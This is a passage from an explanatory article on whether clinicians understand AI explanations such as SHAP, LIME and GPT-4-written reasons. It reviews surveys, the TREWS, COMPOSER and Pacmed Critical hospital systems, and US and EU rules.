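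In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 78% of them nurses, about a model that predicts from admission notes whether a patient will die in hospital. When participants said that highlighted words or written reasons matched their expectations, the researchers recorded the comment under the theme "Explanation is accurate".

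The survey covered four types of explanation, none of which was SHAP. The first used LIME to highlight the words that most affected the prediction. The second highlighted the words with the largest attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how it combines information from different words. The third showed similar past patients, and the fourth gave reasons written by the language model GPT-4.

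GPT-4's reasons were the most popular explanation. Fifteen clinicians preferred them, and 12 preferred LIME. No clinician ranked the attention highlights first, and the similar patients were their least preferred explanation for use in real clinical settings. But a different model had made the prediction. The researchers gave GPT-4 the patient's note and asked for the three best reasons for the predicted outcome and the three best against it. Its reasons could be medically sound and still give no information about how the other model had reached its prediction.

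The attention highlights did come from inside the prediction model, but clinicians found them the least reasonable and the hardest to understand. Twenty-one participants complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome, and some were annoyed to see words such as "of" and "with". A large attention weight does not always mean that the word affected the prediction, so the complaints may have been fair. But if the model had relied on such words, clinicians would have needed to know, and they would still have given poor ratings to an explanation that revealed it.

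Hou and Wang also screened their examples for anything obviously incorrect or irrelevant. As in the German study, this made the explanations more likely to match what participants believed. Screening was sensible for comparing formats, but it means the ratings don't measure how clinicians respond to a strange explanation from a faulty model.

A clinician can agree with a SHAP chart without understanding what its values mean. In the simulated kidney population, for example, a doctor could use medical knowledge alone to accept the plausible result for insulin and reject the surprising one for age.

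Medical knowledge is still useful for checking a model, because an unexpected explanation gives a doctor a reason to investigate. If a heart failure model ignored NT-proBNP, a cardiologist would be right to ask why. But an explanation that matches a doctor's expectations does not show that the prediction is correct. Röber and colleagues point out the danger of confirmation bias, where a simple explanation that fits what a clinician expects hides information that would otherwise have raised doubts.

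### How researchers evaluate explanations

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies in which clinicians gave feedback on decision-support systems with explanations. SHAP was the most common explanation method, used in five studies. Six studies collected feedback through surveys, three through interviews, three through think-aloud sessions and one through focus groups, while the rest combined several approaches. Twelve had fewer than 30 participants, and the smallest had three.

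Gambetti and colleagues did not count how many of the 17 studies tested understanding, and they describe none in which clinicians answered factual questions about what an explanation meant. In the focus groups, clinicians in children's intensive care discussed a system that used SHAP. How much of the information they could absorb varied with their role and their knowledge of predictive models, so an average rating across all staff could hide which groups need help.

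Another study measured how well explanations matched clinicians' beliefs. Before seeing LIME explanations of a sepsis model, ten physicians named the three features they thought the model had used. LIME's explanations included at least two of the features they had named for 69% of patients, and 78% of the physicians' ratings were positive. However, the researchers found that LIME's explanations were inconsistent and cautioned against taking the physicians' positive attitudes as a reason for more trust.

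A study of 42 radiologists, which used heatmaps instead of SHAP, measured what they learned from working with an AI system. They learned more from an accurate system when it explained its results, and took fewer false lessons from an inaccurate one when it did. This is better and more objective evidence than a rating. It shows whether the radiologists improved at their own task, but it doesn't show whether they could say what a heatmap meant.

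The largest evaluation in the survey, with 112 participants, used SHAP in a system that predicts a complication of bleeding around the brain. Developers wanted to make clear how the model worked, while intensive-care clinicians wanted to know whether its output made clinical sense. The two groups may therefore misunderstand each other, since both could call the same chart a good explanation and mean different things.

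Most research on explanations does not involve users. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles in which almost 60% had no evaluation and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a review of 213 studies of the heart, in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. Some of that 11% asked only for opinions, so the share that tested clinicians' understanding is probably much smaller.

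## What is known from use in hospitals

Some hospitals use risk scores that show staff the factors behind an alert. Studies of these systems measure how staff responded to the alerts and what happened to patients, but not whether staff read or understood the listed factors, so they can't show whether the explanations helped.

The best-documented systems warn of sepsis, which doctors need to treat early but can easily miss.

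### How TREWS marks important measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) runs in five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the United States. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its screen. After an alert, doctors and nurses can open a page that lists the patient's measurements, with stars beside the most important ones. Doctors use this page to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more, and they can order treatment there.

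The software stars the measurements that most change the predicted risk when the patient's value is replaced with the population average. It replaces one measurement at a time, runs the model again and checks how far the predicted risk moves. This is the same calculation as Occlusion-1 in the cancer experiment, with an average patient as the baseline, and not SHAP.

Staff see no numbers or ranking, so they can't misread the units, but they also can't tell how much a starred measurement matters. The underlying ranking uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so a star could mark a value that lowered the risk.

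The calculation can also show no effect for obvious warning signs. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of sepsis if a patient's heart rate, breathing rate or both are high, and 5% if neither is. For a patient with both, replacing either value alone with a normal one leaves the prediction at 30%, so neither measurement appears to matter. SHAP would give each 12.5 of the 25 percentage points between 5% and 30%.

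Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one hospital. None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. A doctor who believes this could easily take a star to mean that a value has crossed its threshold, but the study did not test how participants interpreted the stars.

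The clinicians did not think understanding TREWS's logic for an individual patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore which features mattered. They trusted the system because they had seen it work, because colleagues recommended it, or because studies had validated it. They could also check an alert by examining the patient. The developers made this easier by delaying alerts until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

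### What the TREWS logs show

In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) analysed two years of logs from all five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised an alert in 31,591. It flagged 82% of the patients who had sepsis according to a later review of their records.

Doctors or other senior clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, but on only 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they assessed. They entered these judgements on the page with the stars, so the explanation was available when they decided, but the reported results do not show whether they looked at it.

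Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts that they answered and in which the later review found sepsis. An explanation might be most useful for the other 29%, because it could make a doctor reconsider rejecting a correct alert. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct alerts if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. Nobody knows whether the stars changed any of these decisions.

Henry and colleagues suggest that showing the context of an alert may have encouraged clinicians to use TREWS, but they did not test a version without it. Low false-alarm rates and a convenient place in the electronic record could also explain the high response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from another product, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023. It warns that no single cause explains the difference between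 the two systems. They differ in their training data, what they predict and how much support they had from their hospitals.

### Why lower mortality does not show that explanations work

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health introduced it in December 2022. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, an alert appears with the main reasons for the prediction. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately.

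*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports how nurses responded to the model's alerts, which came with reasons. Nurses chose to tell a doctor in more than half of the alerts and closed only about 6% without an answer. The paper does not explain how the software chooses the reasons, so it is unclear whether they are SHAP values.

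In the five months after COMPOSER was introduced, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. The forecast rate without COMPOSER, based on the previous two years, was 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths among 1,152 patients.

Mortality before the introduction was 10.3%, so 1.1 points of the 1.9-point difference come from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible because the five months included winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a study without randomisation cannot establish cause.

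Even if COMPOSER did save these lives, it might have saved as many without listing reasons. Nurses received the reasons together with the score and the alert, and they also had training, regular feedback and a quick way to message the doctor.

The TREWS results have a different problem, which is that they may partly reflect how obvious the sepsis was rather than the effect of the alert. Among patients with sepsis, the first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner after adjustment if a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than if the doctor dismissed it or did not respond. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with confirmation within three hours. A doctor who sees obvious sepsis will probably confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, and might have ordered them just as quickly without TREWS.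 The researchers adjusted for differences between patients but could not adjust for everything the doctor saw at the bedside.

A randomised trial can remove confounding without isolating the effect of an explanation. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, and about 60% did without it. The trial tested the alert as a whole, so it could not measure the effect of any one part.

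| Evidence | Groups compared | Why it cannot isolate the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Alerts that doctors confirmed quickly and other alerts | Both groups of doctors could see the stars |
| COMPOSER | Patients before and after its introduction | The reasons arrived with the score, alert, training and new workflow |
| Thai trial | Patients with the alert and patients with usual care | The comparison covers the whole alert |

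*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The relative reductions were similar for COMPOSER (17%) and confirmed TREWS alerts (18.7%). The studies differ too much for a fair comparison, but there is no sign in these figures that showing the reasons for an alert saves additional lives.

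A hospital could isolate the effect of the reasons by randomly leaving them out of some alerts, but it would also need to follow patients without sepsis. In earlier testing, only about one alert in five was correct at the threshold COMPOSER used. Good reasons might help a nurse recognise the false alarms, but Boussina and colleagues studied outcomes only in patients who had sepsis, so they did not measure, for example, how many other patients received unnecessary antibiotics.

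### A risk score for leaving intensive care

Three Dutch hospitals use Pacmed Critical to help decide when patients can leave intensive care. It estimates the probability that a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of discharge. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) used records from 44,837 patients to test how well Pacmed Critical's models worked across hospitals (*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*).

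According to SHAP values, albumin (a blood protein) and oxygen therapy were important features across the models. The SHAP value for oxygen therapy could mislead a reader in the same way as the one for Mrs Ellis's insulin, because doctors give oxygen to patients who already have trouble breathing.

The study also shows how a SHAP chart could look convincing when the score is badly wrong. Among heart surgery patients at Amsterdam's university hospital, 2.2% returned to intensive care or died within a week. A model trained at another hospital predicted an average risk of 8.5% for them. The SHAP values would still have added up exactly to each prediction, once the model's baseline was included. Pacmed Critical avoids some of this error by using each hospital's own data.

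Even an accurate risk score doesn't show whether a patient should stay another day. Suppose a patient has an 8% risk if she leaves today. If one more day would lower it to 4%, the doctor may want to keep her. If it would still be 8% tomorrow, keeping her would occupy a scarce bed without lowering her risk. The doctor needs an estimate of how her risk differs between the two discharge dates, but the model was trained on patients whom doctors had already decided to discharge.

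A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a plan to test whether Pacmed Critical improves doctors' predictions and changes their discharge decisions. Searches found no published results from this trial, and no study of TREWS, COMPOSER or Pacmed Critical that logged whether staff opened or read an explanation, or that linked reading one to a decision. Hospitals may have unpublished records of this.

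None of these three systems appears to show staff a causal effect estimate. TREWS lets doctors order treatment on the same page as the stars, but the stars do not show how much the treatment would help.

Some tools outside these hospital alert systems combine a risk score with effect estimates. Predict Breast, an online calculator for people who have had surgery for early breast cancer, estimates survival with surgery alone and the extra benefit of treatments such as chemotherapy. It applies average treatment effects from trials to the patient's risk, much like the multiplication method for blood pressure drugs. Searches for this topic found no study of whether hospital staff interpret such estimates correctly in routine use.

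### Published explanations rarely reach clinicians

Researchers publish many more clinical models than hospitals use, and most published models come without an explanation. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies that applied machine learning to kidney disease. Only 16 reported an explanation method. Seven of these used SHAP, including two that also used LIME. None of the 16 thoroughly tested with clinicians whether the explanations were accurate, understandable and useful.

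Two other studies in the review compared a model's performance with clinicians' judgement, but neither used an explicit explanation method. The studies that did produce explanations did not properly test them with clinicians.

A kidney specialist would also have learned little from many of the explanations. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model identified kidney disease that patients already had instead of predicting who would develop it or get worse. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so a chart that ranks creatinine first may largely repeat the definition of the disease. Mrs Ellis's doctor needs a prediction of a future outcome, but the review classified only one of the seven studies with SHAP as making one.

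The evidence is also less varied than the number of studies suggests, because sixty of them used the same public data set of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. A feature that ranks first in many of these studies has not been confirmed in new patients each time. Suleiman and colleagues may have missed some studies because they searched only one database, though it covers both medical and computer science research.

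Explanations seem more common in research on sepsis in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, another 2026 review, found them in 64 studies, and SHAP was the most common method. The explanations usually ranked features across all patients instead of explaining one patient's score. Few studies linked them to clinicians' behaviour or tested them in day-to-day care.

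A SHAP chart can also look plausible when the model predicts poorly. Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained models on the archived records of 20,058 intensive-care patients with atrial fibrillation and tested them on a separate set from the same hospital. Their length-of-stay model explained only about 4% of the variation in that second set. They still used SHAP to identify factors behind long stays, such as kidney problems and low urine output, which make medical sense.

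### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. This condition applies only to the exemption and does not require every risk score to be explained.

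Besides the transparency rule described earlier, the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither law requires SHAP values, effect estimates, or a comprehension test for clinicians. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff can interpret a score correctly will have to test them itself, because logs of answered alerts don't contain that information.
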